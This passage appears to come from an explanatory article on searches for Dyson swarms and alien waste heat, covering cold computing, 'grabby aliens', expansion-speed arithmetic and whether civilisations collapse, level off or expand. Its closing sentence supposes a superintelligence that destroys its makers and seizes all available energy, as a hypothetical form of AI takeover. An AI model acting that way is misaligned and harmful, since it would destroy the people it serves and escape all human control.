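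Very cold waste heat could also escape notice. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that builders short of material would run their computers warm, while those who wanted to make their energy last as long as possible would run them cold. Cold computers would show up at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio, which WISE did not observe. Curtis and colleagues describe an earlier search by Lacki for galaxies enclosed in screens only slightly warmer than the radiation that fills space. It found none among about three million galaxies, but it could not have detected partial screens. A civilisation lying dormant until the universe cools might give off almost no heat, and *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) adds that one trying to hide might disguise its heat as something natural.

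We can infer little from this about a single case. Humanity, or its machines, could be the first in the neighbourhood to build a swarm. A confirmed swarm around another star would show that swarms can be built, but we could not tell from its infrared glow whether its builders had been forced to leave their planet or whether anyone lived there.

### Why observers might always find an empty neighbourhood

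The sky may also look empty because of where observers can evolve. If an expanding civilisation takes over every star and planet it reaches, new species are unlikely to evolve there afterwards. Observers like humans would then arise only in places that no such civilisation has reached, so they would find their own neighbourhood empty even if expanding civilisations were fairly common in the universe. The economist Robin Hanson has developed this argument and calls the expanding civilisations "grabby aliens".

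Curtis and colleagues note that settlers travelling at 0.1% to 1% of the speed of light could cross a galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so if such settlers had set out from anywhere in the Milky Way long ago, they would probably have reached the Earth before humans evolved.

For other galaxies, the argument depends on speed. If a civilisation starts at distance d and expands at speed V, the time between its light arriving and its settlers arriving is

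d/V − d/c

where c is the speed of light. From 100 million light years away, settlers moving at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about a million years after their first light. Few observers would happen to live in that short interval. At 10% of the speed of light the interval would be 900 million years, and observers would have plenty of time to notice. The absence of bright galaxies is therefore still good evidence against slow expansion being common.

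The argument doesn't cover civilisations that build a swarm around their own star and stay there, because they wouldn't stop others from evolving. Project Hephaistos looks for civilisations of this kind. They are also the only kind we would expect from the claim about energy needs, at least until demand exceeded a whole star's output.

### Collapse, levelling off or expansion

Balbi and Lingam, who calculated how waste heat warms a planet, write that a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing could collapse, level off or expand into space. Each outcome fits the lack of detections in a different way.

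Collapse could happen quickly by astronomical standards. At 1% growth a year, humanity's energy use would take about 840 years to reach 88,000 TW, the level at which the Earth would start to lose its water. If most civilisations ended like that, few would exist at any one time and none would have built a swarm. A civilisation that levelled off could survive for millions of years without these searches detecting it. One that expanded into space would also stay hidden if it stopped at a few thousand terawatts, but not if it captured much of its star's light.

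If technological civilisations are common, the search results suggest that they collapse or level off rather than expand without limit. But a single civilisation that kept expanding could fill a galaxy, so whatever stops expansion would have to stop almost all of them. Rarity is at least as good an explanation, because it doesn't require a limit that applies to almost every civilisation.

A superintelligence that destroyed its makers and then took all the energy it could get would produce as much waste heat as a living civilisation that did the same, so an AI takeover would not be a convincing form of collapse here.
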